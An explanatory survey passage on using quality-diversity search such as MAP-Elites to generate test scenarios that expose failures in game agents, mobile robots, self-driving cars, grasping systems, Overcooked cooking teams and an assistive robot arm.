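Each partner is an ordered list of 15 rules, such as "discard your oldest card", and follows the first rule that applies. One measure was how often the partner gave a hint when it could. The other was its aversion to risk, measured as the average probability, given what it knew, that the cards it played were playable. The objective was the partner's average score when playing with a copy of itself.

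After a million candidates, 326 of the 400 cells held a partner that scored above zero. The best averaged 20.51 points, and the average across filled cells was 8.20. Partners from further runs chose the same action as their counterparts from the same cell in only 58% of situations, so a challenger can't predict a partner's moves from its cell alone.

Scoring potential partners by how well they play with copies of themselves may exclude some useful ones. Canaan and colleagues describe a hypothetical player that never gives a hint until someone else does. Two copies of it would never give hints and would score badly, though the same player might do well with a partner that hints freely. The search would tend to discard this player, even though a challenger could easily meet one like it. Canaan and colleagues also question their practice of giving every partner equal weight in a challenger's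 final score.

In a follow-up study, *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) built an agent that chose its strategy according to its partner's cell. They replaced risk aversion with a measure of how much a partner knew about the cards it played, which an observer can work out from public information. In one comparison, the agent averaged 12.99 points when told the correct cell, compared with 12.25 for a single all-round strategy. When it had to infer the cell from play, its average fell to 10.37. The researchers think the agent's own play changed how its partner behaved and so distorted the estimate. The same problem could arise with any simulated person who reacts to a robot, because the behaviour measured during the test would depend on both of them.

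### Testing the agent instead of the game

Playtesting and safety testing can use the same simulation of a program playing a dungeon. A game developer tries other players in the same dungeon to learn about the dungeon, while a safety engineer learns about the program by running the same program in other dungeons. In robotics, the engineer varies scenarios instead of dungeons, and these can include simulated people.

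| | Playtesting a game | Safety-testing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The game | The agent under test |
| What the search alters | The player | The environment and any simulated people |
| Typical objective | Playing well or quickly | Poor performance by the agent under test |
| Measures | How the player behaves | Properties of the scenario and of what happens in it |
| What a cell holds | The best player found with that style | The worst result found in that kind of scenario |

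The MAP-Elites loop stays the same, but the new objective can change which solution it keeps. Suppose two dungeons fall in the same cell, and the fixed program wins 90% of its games in one and 20% in the other. A search for levels that this program can beat would keep the easier dungeon, with a score of 90. A search for failures would score the two dungeons 10 and 80, and keep the harder one.

Chance can distort both kinds of search. The *Hanabi* program replays an elite's games before each comparison, because otherwise a mediocre partner could keep its place indefinitely after one lucky set of games. In a search for failures, a freak accident could likewise keep its place in a cell and hide a recurring weakness.

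The *Hanabi* work lies partway between the two columns. It tests the challenger but does not use it to generate the partners, so researchers can reuse a pool of partners for any number of challengers. In a search for failures, the agent under test takes part in every evaluation, and the search uses its results to target its weaknesses. This should find failures with fewer simulations, but the archive is then specific to that agent, and engineers who retrain it would need to run the tests again.

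Reversing the objective also removes a safeguard that level designers could take for granted. A dungeon whose key lies behind a solid wall scores low when the objective rewards progress, and a better dungeon eventually replaces it in its cell. If the objective rewards failure instead, it gets a perfect score because no player could ever win it.

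## Generated tests for mobile robots, grippers and self-driving cars

A search that rewards failure needs another way to exclude impossible tests, such as dungeons whose key lies behind a wall. Roboticists faced this problem before they started using quality-diversity search. In an early example, *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software using Procedural Content Generation*, Arnold and Alexander (2013) generated 500 random worlds, ran a simulated robot in each, and ranked the worlds by how dangerously the robot behaved. They used neither an archive nor a search.

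Arnold and Alexander had two reasons for borrowing from games. Writing one complex test situation by hand can take an engineer weeks, which limits how many anyone can try. People who write tests may also overlook the same things as people who write the software. In a classic experiment they cite, different programmers working from the same specification made largely similar errors.

### Random worlds for a mobile robot

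Each situation consisted of a map, one or more robots, and a route for each robot. The map began as Perlin noise, a random pattern used in computer graphics. The program made the pattern coarser, turned every spot above a threshold into an obstacle, and adjusted the threshold until obstacles covered the desired share of the map. Depending on the settings, the map looked like a cave, a neighbourhood or a rocky desert.

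The program then placed the robots on open ground and picked random destinations. It used A*, the same algorithm that tested the Mario levels, to look for a route to each destination, and picked another destination if it found none. Finally, it deleted many of the points along each route, so that the robots had to find their own way around some obstacles.

Even on an open route, a robot may hit something that is moving. Each situation had one robot under test and up to five "dumb" robots, which followed their routes without avoiding anything. The robot under test scanned the 180 degrees in front of it with a laser and steered by smoothed nearness diagrams, an established obstacle-avoidance method that came with the robot software.

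A monitoring program logged events such as collisions and near misses, and each event added penalty points. Coming too close to another robot, for example, added 10 points, plus one for every second it lasted. Arnold and Alexander set these values by trial and error.

The average situation scored 61 points, while the top three scored 3,064, 1,574 and 988. In the first, the robot rounded a corner and hit a dumb robot outside its field of view. It still couldn't see the other robot after the collision, so it kept pushing. In the second, the two robots started close together on opposing routes, and the robot under test kept switching between passing on the left and on the right, colliding repeatedly. In the third, it saw a dumb robot coming and could have escaped at full speed, but its steering method slows it down near obstacles, so the other robot hit it.

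Arnold and Alexander found the third case the most interesting because it revealed a weakness in the steering method itself. It scored only a third as much as the first case, in which the robot kept gaining points by pushing against something it couldn't see. The score measured how bad the consequences of a failure were, not how much an engineer would learn from it.

The score does seem to have worked as a filter, though. Ten other situations sampled from the top 50 all contained accidents or other abnormal behaviour. A sample of a tenth of the 227 situations that scored below ten points revealed nothing that the score had missed. Arnold and Alexander did not compare the method with hand-written tests, but suggested doing so as a next step. They also left open how much of the range of possible situations the 500 had covered, which they called "situation coverage".

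The simulator, Player/Stage, modelled laser sensors and collisions in some detail, but only in a flat world. Arnold and Alexander thought this acceptable for a proof of concept and recommended a more realistic simulator for later work. The same control code can run on a physical robot, so an engineer could check a suspected fault there.

They were wary of searching for situations with ever higher scores, because such a search might concentrate on a few faults with severe consequences. They raised the same concern about a 2009 method by Nguyen and colleagues, which evolved difficult situations for a simulated robot but did not establish whether these revealed different faults or increasingly severe consequences of the same one.

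### Roads that evolve to push a car out of its lane

*Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Müller and Fraser, 2019) introduced AsFault, a program that evolves roads on which a simulated car fails to keep to its lane. Müller's *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) had described such a method in detail and credited racing games as an influence. Game researchers had already evolved race tracks with varied bends and speeds, and one of these searches, guided by players' ratings, produced tracks that became an official part of the racing game TORCS.

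In Müller's encoding, a lane is two lines a constant distance apart. A segment is straight or curved and has one lane in each direction. A road is a chain of segments that crosses a square map from edge to edge, and several intersecting roads form a network. In each test, the car has to follow a given path through the network.

The search produces new tests in three ways. "Join" cuts two roads at random points and swaps their ends. In an invented example, one road runs straight, left, right, straight and the other runs left, straight, right. Cutting the first after two segments and the second after one gives the new roads straight, left, straight, right and left, right, straight. "Merge" pools the roads of two networks and divides them between two new networks. Mutation replaces a single segment with a random one.

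The part of a road after a cut has to shift and turn to line up with its new beginning, so these operations often make the road invalid. The program rejects roads that cross themselves, stop short of the map's edge or only partly overlap another road, as well as networks whose roads do not all connect. After each rejection it may try again, but it becomes more likely to give up each time. If a generation has too few valid tests, the program adds the best tests from the previous generation to make up the number.

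Müller argues that because the lanes have no gaps, the car always has a chance to reach the goal without leaving its lane, so any failure is the car's fault. This guarantee serves the same purpose as a playability check in games, but it comes from how the program builds the road rather than from a player completing the level. The argument is a little optimistic, since a lane may turn more tightly than the car can.

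The objective is the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. A road that makes the car drift a metre scores better than one that makes it drift half a metre, so the search can make progress before it finds a failure. Müller treats the car as a single point in the middle of its rear axle. This makes the test more lenient, because a front wheel can cross the line without counting. His roads are flat, of constant width, and free of obstacles.

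Gambi and colleagues used AsFault to test two self-driving systems. They report that it was more efficient than random testing and caused up to two times more lane departures. This supports using search, but the figure is a best case, and counting departures does not address Arnold and Alexander's concern.

Müller did consider variety important and measured it in his sets of tests. Another student thesis, *Comparing novelty search and multi-objective search for testing self-driving car software* (Fierbeck, 2019), applied novelty search to the same problem. A related project, *DRiVERSITY* (2018), aimed for driving scenarios that were diverse and critical but still realistic. It separated situations that are hard for both computers and humans from those that expose a peculiarity of one driving program, a distinction that cannot be made from the distance to the lane's centre.

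### Objects that vary in how hard they are to grasp

Researchers have used MAP-Elites to generate objects as well as roads for robot testing. They usually test robotic grasping on whatever household items they have to hand, which makes success rates hard to compare across studies. Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2020), in *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset*, used MAP-Elites to fill a grid with objects that range from simple to complex and from easy to hard to grasp.

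A small neural network defines each object by determining which points in a block of space are solid. The program keeps only the largest connected piece and removes any features too thin for a 3D printer, because the objects must be printed to test a physical robot.

The first measure, complexity, comes from the angles on the object's surface. At each corner j of the surface mesh, the program adds up the angles φ of the triangles that meet there and subtracts the sum from a full turn:

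Φⱼ = 2π − Σ φᵢ.

On a flat patch the result is zero, and at the corner of a cube it is 90 degrees. The program sorts these values into narrow ranges and calculates their entropy,

H = −Σ p(b) log p(b),

where p(b) is the share of values in range b. An object with a few kinds of corner scores low, and one with many kinds scores high.

The second measure is difficulty. A grasp planner samples 100 two-fingered grasps of the object and estimates how secure each would be. The measure is the 75th percentile of these estimates, so a low value means the object is hard to grasp.

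Each cell held up to four objects, which, unusually, competed on how much they differed from the ten most similar objects anywhere in the archive. This is essentially the novelty search score applied inside a MAP-Elites grid, so the search favored variety within cells as well as between them.

After 200,000 candidates, the archive held 2,331 objects, or 93% of the 2,500 it had room for. The empty places were at the extremes, such as those for simple objects that are hard to grasp. Objects from YCB, a standard set of household items, covered 3% of the same grid, and the much larger Dex-Net 2.0 collection covered 37%. The comparison somewhat favors EGAD, because Morrison and colleagues designed its search to fill this grid.

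Unlike the road tests, this work also included physical trials. Morrison and colleagues picked 49 objects spread evenly over the grid, 3D-printed them, and had a robot arm try to lift each one 20 times. A neural network called GG-CNN chose the grasps from depth images. The arm succeeded in 58% of the 980 attempts, with an average of 69% for the seven easiest objects and 40% for the seven hardest. At least on average, then, the objects calculated to be harder to grasp were also harder for a real gripper.

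The exceptions revealed two effects that a single success rate would have hidden. GG-CNN set the depth of a grasp relative to the grasp's centre, so it gripped too shallowly on some simple objects that should have been easy. Some knobbly objects were easier than expected because the gripper's soft silicone fingertips moulded around the bumps.

Like the *Hanabi* partners, the objects can be reused by other researchers, because they were generated without GG-CNN. Using difficulty as a measure instead of the objective also keeps easy objects in the archive. Without them, GG-CNN's difficulty with easy objects would have gone unnoticed.

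### Maps of where a system fails

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) completed the reversal by building an archive of failures of one particular system. According to the paper, it was the first use of this kind of search to test deep learning systems. It runs MAP-Elites on two kinds of test: images of handwritten digits for a program that recognises them, and roads for a self-driving car.

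For digits, the objective is the recogniser's confidence in the correct answer minus its confidence in the best wrong one. For roads, it is the smallest margin that the car kept from the edge of its lane, w/2 − d, where w is the lane's width and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre. A negative value means that the recogniser got the digit wrong or the car left its lane, so the search looks for the lowest value in each cell.

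Game designers had mostly chosen their measures by intuition. Zohdinasab and colleagues instead looked at sample digits and roads, described how they differed, and rated each sample on those features. They then searched for a calculation that agreed with the ratings.

| Test | Feature | Calculation | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Boldness | Number of light pixels | 0.67 |
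| Digit | Discontinuity | Total distance between successive parts of the digit | 0.90 |
| Digit | Rotation | Slope of a line fitted through the digit | 0.43 |
| Road | Smoothness | Radius of the tightest bend | 0.58 |
| Road | Complexity | Number of turns | 0.63 |
| Road | Orientation | Number of compass directions covered | 0.66 |

The researchers dropped the smoothness of digits because the raters often disagreed on it and the best calculation had a correlation of only 0.05. This check helps guard against measures that mean nothing to a person, though the raters were the researchers themselves.

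For the car, they added two driving measures, how much its steering angle varied and its average distance from the lane's centre. Each archive combined two measures. The car was steered by a neural network that had learned from an autopilot on 30 random roads.

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with two other tools, DLFuzz and DeepJanus. DLFuzz alters the pixels of an image directly, so it could not generate roads. DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar tests where the system passes one and fails the other. Each tool ran 30 times on digits for one hour per run, and DeepHyperion and DeepJanus each ran 10 times on roads for ten hours per run. The table gives the average number of failures per run.

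| System | DeepHyperion, depending on the measures | DeepJanus | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser | 1,163 to 7,292 | 43 | 111 |
| Self-driving car | 140 to 213 | 5 | – |

Many of these failures shared a cell. With both driving measures, which gave the best result for the car, DeepHyperion found failures in an average of 53.4 cells, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. But DeepJanus found only about five failures per run, so nearly every one fell in its own cell. Finding so few is less surprising for a tool that looks for the boundary between success and failure and does not try to collect as many failures as it can.

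The archives also showed where failures cluster. Zohdinasab and colleagues marked a cell as dangerous if more than 80% of the tests generated for it failed, provided that there were enough tests to be fairly confident. The recogniser often failed on thin digits that leaned to the left. It also misread bold fives whose lower stroke curled into a circle, which it could take for a six or a nine. (The program assumes that an altered five is still a five, which a person might dispute.)

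The car's results are harder to interpret. Sorting roads by their tightest bend and number of turns revealed no dangerous region, but sorting them by both driving measures revealed a clear one. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that measures of behaviour may better describe the conditions that lead to failure. Another explanation is that one of the driving measures partly repeats the objective, because a car that drives far from the lane's centre on average is more likely to cross the edge. A dangerous region defined by driving measures also doesn't tell an engineer which roads to worry about. The 80% figure refers to tests that the search bred from earlier failures and near misses, so it is a poor guide to how often the car would fail on ordinary roads.

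DeepHyperion required a road to fit on the map, not to cross itself, and to end somewhere other than where it started. None of these rules limits how sharp a bend can be, which could matter. *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), which introduced DeepJanus, had earlier found that for a well-trained lane-keeping system, the boundary between success and failure consisted almost entirely of unrealistic roads that violated good practice in civil engineering. A poorly trained system also failed on many valid roads. As a system improves, a larger share of its remaining failures may therefore be on roads that nobody would build.

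### How competitions score test generators

By 2021 there were enough road generators for a competition, which organisers ran yearly as part of a workshop on software testing. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports on the fourth edition, in which three tools had to generate roads that made two driving programs leave their lane. The programs were BeamNG.AI, which follows hand-written rules and came with the simulator, and Dave-2, which is a neural network.

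The organisers counted only valid roads. A valid road could not cross itself or leave the map, and unlike in DeepHyperion, it could not turn too sharply. At least 96% of the tools' roads were valid. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Birchler and colleagues, 2024) reports a share of about 50% for Frenetic, an earlier generator.

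The final ranking depended on the variety of the failures, not on their number. For each driving program, the organisers calculated

D = 0.5 · F + 0.25 · C + 0.25 · E.

F is the share of cells with a failure in a grid like DeepHyperion's, with two measures for the road and two for the driving. For C and E, a program first grouped similar failures from all the tools into clusters. C is the share of clusters in which a tool had at least one failure, and E is how evenly its failures were spread over them. The organisers calculated the measures only for the 30 metres before and after the point where the car left its lane, so a tool could not raise its score by adding an unusual stretch of road elsewhere.

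Each tool had six three-hour runs on each driving program. The failures in the table are averages per run.

| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Failures, Dave-2 | D, BeamNG.AI | D, Dave-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 16.8 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 2.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

OptAngle made BeamNG.AI fail three to four times as often as the other tools, but it came last because the ranking scored variety and its failures were much alike. On Dave-2, however, the variety score partly reflects the number of failures, because a tool that finds only two or three per run cannot cover many clusters. CRAG won overall because of its results on Dave-2, where it found several times as many failures as the others.

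The winner did not use MAP-Elites. CRAG systematically combines broad descriptions of a road, then searches for exact shapes that fit each combination. AmbieGenVAE searches the latent space of a neural network trained on valid and varied tests, much as the Mario researchers searched the latent space of their GAN. The organisers used the grid of measures, originally a way to guide a search, to judge the results of other kinds of search.

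The number of failures also depends on the threshold the organisers set. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 kilometres per hour and Dave-2 at up to 25. To get failures from the slower car, the organisers set its tolerance for leaving the lane at 0.10, compared with 0.85 for BeamNG.AI. Some of Dave-2's failures would therefore have counted as passes for BeamNG.AI.

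## Kitchen layouts that make two cooks coordinate badly

The road generators borrowed a general idea from games, but Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, reused the level generator that had filled archives with Mario scenes to test a team of two agents. Most research on human-robot teams had concentrated on improving the robot's program. They wanted to show that the layout of a shared workspace can change how well a person and a robot work together, even if the program stays the same.

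The researchers used a simplified simulator of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook and serve dishes together. The simulator comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). A cook carries three onions to a pot, one at a time, waits for the soup to cook, puts it on a dish and takes it to a serving counter. The two cooks, who can get in each other's way, have 100 time steps to deliver two soups.

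### From Mario scenes to usable kitchens

Fontaine and Nikolaidis worked on both studies, and the kitchen study reused most of the software from the Mario study. The GAN had the same design, with 32 numbers as input, and CMA-ME ran with the same settings for the same 10,000 evaluations. Only the training examples were new. The team copied 77 kitchens by hand from *Overcooked* and its sequel, then mirrored them to get 308.

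Each evaluation has four steps.

1. CMA-ME proposes 32 numbers, which the GAN turns into a kitchen of 15 by 10 tiles.
2. A constraint solver edits the kitchen until it is usable.
3. Two simulated cooks prepare the soups.
4. The cooks' behaviour determines which cell of the archive the kitchen competes for.

The Mario generator had no equivalent of step 2, which came from *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020). Zhang and colleagues trained a GAN on 50 dungeons from a simple version of *Zelda*, but only 24.3% of the new dungeons it generated were playable. Repair took 0.13 seconds on average and made all of them playable.

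For kitchens, the solver enforces these rules:

- Each tile holds exactly one thing, and the kitchen contains one human cook and one robot.
- There are one or two of each station (onion dispenser, dish dispenser, pot and serving counter), and at most six stations in total.
- Counters or stations fill the whole border, so the cooks cannot walk out.
- An open path leads from the human cook to every station, every floor tile and the robot.

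The solver treats the last rule as a flow problem. The human's tile is a source, every target must receive one unit of flow, and nothing can flow out of a counter or station. If the human can reach the robot, the robot can normally reach everything the human can. Fontaine and colleagues acknowledge an exception when the floor is a single line of tiles, because neither cook can get past the other.

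Many kitchens satisfy these rules, so the solver looks for the one closest to the GAN's proposal. The penalty is 1 for each tile an object is moved and 20 for each object deleted. Adding an object has no penalty of its own because something else must be moved or deleted to make room for it.

The small kitchen on the left below is an invented example. P is a pot, O an onion dispenser, D a dish dispenser, S a serving counter and C a plain counter. H and R are the cooks, and dots are floor.

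```
Before             After
P C O C S C        C P O C S C
C . H . . O        C . H . . D
C . . R . C        C . . R . C
C C O C C C        C C O C C C
```

The kitchen generated by the GAN has three faults: the cooks can't reach the pot in the corner, there is no dish dispenser, and there is one onion dispenser too many. Swapping the pot with the counter beside it moves two objects by one tile each, for a penalty of 2. Replacing an onion dispenser with a dish dispenser fixes the other two faults, for a penalty of 20. The total penalty is 22, and the rest of the kitchen is unchanged.

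Penalising moves lightly helps preserve a layout's character. In one *Zelda* dungeon with a hole in its wall, a solver that minimised only the number of changed tiles replaced an enemy with a wall. With the penalties for moving and deleting, it swapped the enemy with a neighbouring piece of wall and kept all the enemies.

Other kitchen generators do not repair broken layouts. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes one that places stations at random and then checks that both players can make and deliver soup. The generator in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses the walls from five standard kitchens and puts the essential stations where players can reach them. Both methods are simpler than repair, but neither can make a promising broken layout usable.

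### Why playability left the objective

In the Mario study, the objective was how far a playing agent got through a scene. Nikolaidis gives two reasons for abandoning that approach. First, a search has only one objective, and the researcher may want to use it for something else, such as the cooks' performance as a team, which can conflict with playability. Second, the search spends many evaluations on broken layouts. That would have wasted a lot of computation here, because some of the cooks' actions were random and each kitchen needed up to 50 simulations to get stable results.

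The conflict is greatest in a search for failures, because a kitchen with no pot would score as highly as the dungeon whose key lies behind a wall. With repair, the search never evaluates such a kitchen, so the objective can measure something about the cooks.

Repair also separates scenes that cannot be finished from scenes that the agent plays too badly to finish, which the Mario objective did not do. A repaired kitchen meets explicit rules that do not depend on any agent's skill, so if two cooks still fail to deliver soup there, the cause is more likely to be how they work together. However, somebody has to write the rules correctly, and Fontaine and colleagues list this manual work among their method's limitations.

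### The cooks and the kitchens they struggled in

The researchers tested two kinds of team. In one, both cooks followed a joint plan computed in advance. In the other, the robot had to guess what the human was doing. It kept a probability for each possible subtask, such as fetching an onion, and raised the probability of subtasks that the human seemed to be moving towards. It then used a method called QMDP to choose the subtask with the best expected outcome, assuming, for simplicity, that it would know the human's subtask from the next step on.

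The simulated human followed fixed rules. It picked the most urgent subtask without considering the robot. If the two got stuck, both acted at random until they were free.

One set of measures compared the two cooks' workloads by subtracting the human's count from the robot's for onions carried, dishes carried and soups delivered. Another described fluency, or how smoothly the cooks' actions fit together, by the share of time both cooks were active (concurrent motion) and the number of steps they spent stuck.

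When the cooks followed a joint plan, the kitchens where the work was divided most unevenly had all their stations along a narrow corridor. The best available plan was for the cook inside the corridor to do everything. In the kitchens where the work was divided evenly, the stations stood side by side and both cooks could easily reach them. These compact kitchens worked less well without a joint plan. In one, whichever cook reached the onions first blocked the other and did all the work. In kitchens with two pots, each cook could work independently near one of the pots.

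Kitchens with long corridors scored poorly on the fluency measures because one cook had to wait for the other to come out. In a single run, CMA-ME found 624 kitchens that differed in fluency, and random search found 563. Across five runs of each, CMA-ME also covered more of the grid, but its advantage was much smaller than in the Mario study, where it had covered nearly twice as much. The extra kitchens it found tended to be unusual, such as those with narrow dead ends.

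To look for failures, Fontaine and colleagues also paired the human with a reference robot in the same kitchen, to show that a better result was possible. This robot always had access to the human's current subtask. The objective was the reference team's performance minus that of the team whose robot had to guess the subtask.

A team's performance score is a five-digit number. The first digit is the number of soups delivered, the next two digits are the time steps left after the second soup, and the last two are the time steps left after the first soup. A team that delivers soups at steps 20 and 60 scores 24,080. The kitchens in this table are invented.

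| Kitchen | Reference robot | Guessing robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations far apart | 20,250 | 20,250 | 0 |
| Tight corridor | 24,080 | 10,070 | 14,010 |
| No pot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A kitchen that is slow for everyone scores nothing under this objective, and the kitchen with no pot would score nothing too. This makes the objective safer than rewarding failure alone, even without repair, though the search would still waste simulations on broken kitchens.

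In one kitchen from the resulting archive, the cooks got stuck in a corridor and the random moves sent the human back towards the onion dispenser. The robot inferred that the human wanted an onion, so it stayed put and blocked the way to the dishes. In another kitchen, the human picked up an onion just as the robot filled the only pot. With nowhere to put the onion, the human walked to the pot and waited in the robot's way.

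### Twelve kitchens with human players

A generated kitchen is useful only if its effects don't depend entirely on the simulated human. To test this, Fontaine and colleagues first made the simulated human act at random some of the time and checked whether the kitchens still ranked in the same order on each measure. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change. With 10% random actions, the correlation was 0.76 for time stuck and 0.67 for concurrent motion. For the difference in soups delivered, it was only 0.39 among the kitchens generated for good performance.

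They then recruited 27 people to play with the guessing robot online. Each person played in 12 kitchens: three with an even workload in simulation, three with an uneven one, three with high fluency and three with low fluency.

The workload was again more uneven in the "uneven" kitchens for onions (z = 3.97, p < 0.001) and soups delivered (z = 2.57, p = 0.01), but the difference for dishes was not significant. Concurrent motion was higher in the high-fluency kitchens (z = 4.54, p < 0.001). This is the largest z-value the test can produce with 27 participants, so every participant must have shown a difference in this direction.

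Time stuck did not differ significantly, because people quickly gave way to the robot. This measure had held up best when random actions were added to the simulated human's behavior, but that noise test could not have predicted the result with real people, because random actions do not reproduce the way a person steps aside.

Most participants said that long, narrow paths made a kitchen harder, especially if there was no other route. One praised the robot for standing aside in a narrow passage, while others complained that it blocked them or did not pass them items. To let the robot plan in real time, the researchers had not programmed it to pass items.

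### Is it the cooks or the kitchen?

In the human study, the same robot program coordinated better in some kitchens than in others. But an uneven workload is not necessarily a failure, because in a corridor kitchen it may be the fastest way to make soup, and even a perfect joint plan divides the work unevenly there.

The failure search gives stronger evidence that the cooks were at fault, because the reference robot did better in the same kitchen with the same simulated human. It still doesn't show which cook was at fault. The robot misread a random step because of a flaw in how it interpreted movement, which its designers could correct. But it was a flaw in the simulated human's rules that made it wait in front of the full pot, where a real person would probably have moved. The reference robot also knew something that no real robot could know for certain, so part of the difference between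 the two robots may be unavoidable. It would have been fairer to compare the robot with another that had the same information.

Another way to separate the two causes is to keep the kitchens fixed and change the cooks, as Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) did with the five standard kitchens in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents separately, each by playing with a copy of itself, and measured how many points the agents lost when paired with one another. They then trained ten more agents, starting their practice games from situations that had arisen in mixed pairs.

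| Kitchen | Points lost, ordinary training | Points lost, varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

Much of the loss disappeared without any change to the kitchens, so it was largely a fault in the agents. Gessler and colleagues attribute it mainly to situations the agents had never practised, and less to incompatible ways of working. The fault hardly showed in the first two kitchens, so a researcher who tested only there would have concluded that the agents cooperated well with strangers.

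Researchers using *Overcooked* have mostly varied the partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on cooperation with unfamiliar partners in the game, nearly all of which leave out unfamiliar kitchens. In their tests, agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones. An agent trained with varied partners in varied kitchens did better in the new kitchens, and also scored highest with 73 human players in two of the standard kitchens, which it had not seen in training. The varied kitchens came from a random generator, so the result supports varied training but doesn't show whether QD search would produce better training kitchens.

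Sometimes it makes more sense to change the layout, which a warehouse owner can do but a company selling robots for customers' kitchens cannot. In *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) used MAP-Elites and repair to search for warehouse layouts that maximize the number of tasks robots finish per time step. Warehouses usually group shelves in rectangular blocks, which help human workers find goods but cause congestion among large numbers of robots, even with state-of-the-art route planners. The new layouts reduced congestion and in some cases allowed twice as many robots.

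## Failures of an assistive robot arm

In the kitchens, the person and the robot each controlled their own cook, but in shared autonomy they control the same machine. A person with a disability might steer a robot arm with a joystick while a program guesses which object they want and helps the arm towards it. The help is useful because a joystick controls only a few of the arm's possible movements at a time. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used MAP-Elites to look for situations in which this help goes wrong.

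Many earlier systems helped only once they were fairly sure of the person's goal. In a feeding experiment by Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, a system of this kind helped for only 31% of the time on average. The alternative, hindsight optimisation, helps from the start. It uses QMDP, like the guessing robot in the kitchens, to choose the movement a with the lowest expected cost:

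Q(a) = Σ p(g) · Q_g(a), summed over all objects,

where p(g) is the probability that the person wants object g, and Q_g(a) is the cost of making that movement and then going on to g. If two bottles both stand to the left, the arm moves left before the program knows which one the person wants.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had already tested the method with ten people, who picked up a canteen, a block and a glass. The participants were faster and used the joystick less than with an older system. They still tended to prefer the older system, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who preferred the older system often pushed against the arm's own movements.

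Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose hindsight optimisation because it was widely used and had worked well in their experience. Its guesses also affect the arm's movements, so testing the two separately would not show how the whole system behaves.

### Nine numbers and three measures

In the basic scenario, two bottles stand somewhere in an area of 25 by 20 centimetres in front of the arm, and the operator wants one of them. The simulated operator follows a straight line from the robot's hand to that bottle, with five waypoints. The search can shift each waypoint sideways by up to 5 centimetres. Nine numbers therefore define each scenario, four for the bottles' coordinates and five for the shifts.

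The operator pushes the joystick towards the next waypoint, and pushes harder when the waypoint is further away. In pilot studies, real users made strong corrections and then eased off as the robot took over.

The objective is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds, so slower scenarios score higher. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used three measures, two at a time.

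- **Distance between goals.** This is the distance from the bottle the operator wants to the nearest other one, from 0 to 32 centimetres, in 25 ranges.
- **Human variation.** This combines the five shifts as √(d₁² + … + d₅²), from 0 to about 11 centimetres, in 100 ranges. Shifts of 1, 2, 0, 2 and 0 centimetres give √9 = 3.
- **Human rationality.** This is a number β from 0 to 1,000, in 101 ranges, which describes how consistently the operator's commands point at the bottle.

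To estimate β, the program assumes that an operator chooses a command u with probability

P(u) ∝ exp(−β · (‖u‖ + ‖x + u − g‖)),

where x is the position of the robot's hand and g is the bottle. The bracket adds the length of the movement to the distance that would remain afterwards, so it is smallest when the movement heads straight for the bottle. An operator with a high β nearly always makes such movements, and one with a β of zero moves at random. The program picks the value that best explains the commands. It uses β only to sort scenarios, and the nine numbers still determine what the operator does.

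Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how noisy the operator's input can be before the system fails, and how far apart two objects must be for it to tell which one the operator wants. An archive sorted by noise and distance can address both questions, at least for this simulated operator. They chose not to use an ordinary optimiser to search for the single scenario in which the arm does worst, because such scenarios are easy to find and unlikely to happen. For example, an operator who always pushes the joystick in the wrong direction will make the arm fail, but an engineer learns little from that. The time limit makes a single worst case even less informative, since all scenarios that run out of time score the same.

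### Results after 10,000 scenarios

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, the ordinary optimiser from the Mario and *Hearthstone* studies. They ran each algorithm for five trials of 10,000 scenarios on each of three archives, one of which added a third bottle. The table gives average coverage and then average QD-score.

| Algorithm | Distance and rationality, two bottles | Distance and variation, two bottles | Distance and variation, three bottles |
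|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22.3%; 3,464 | 48.4%; 7,782 | 41.9%; 7,586 |
| CMA-ES | 24.8%; 4,540 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 34.5%; 7,265 |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8%; 10,128 | 63.0%; 11,216 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

MAP-Elites did best on both figures in all three archives, and every comparison was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, neither figure is a count of failures, because a scenario that takes four seconds also fills a cell. In the first archive, the average time per filled cell (the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells) was about 6.4 seconds for MAP-Elites, 7.3 for CMA-ES and 6.2 for random sampling. CMA-ES therefore kept scenarios that were harder for the arm on average, but MAP-Elites scored higher because it found many more kinds of scenario.

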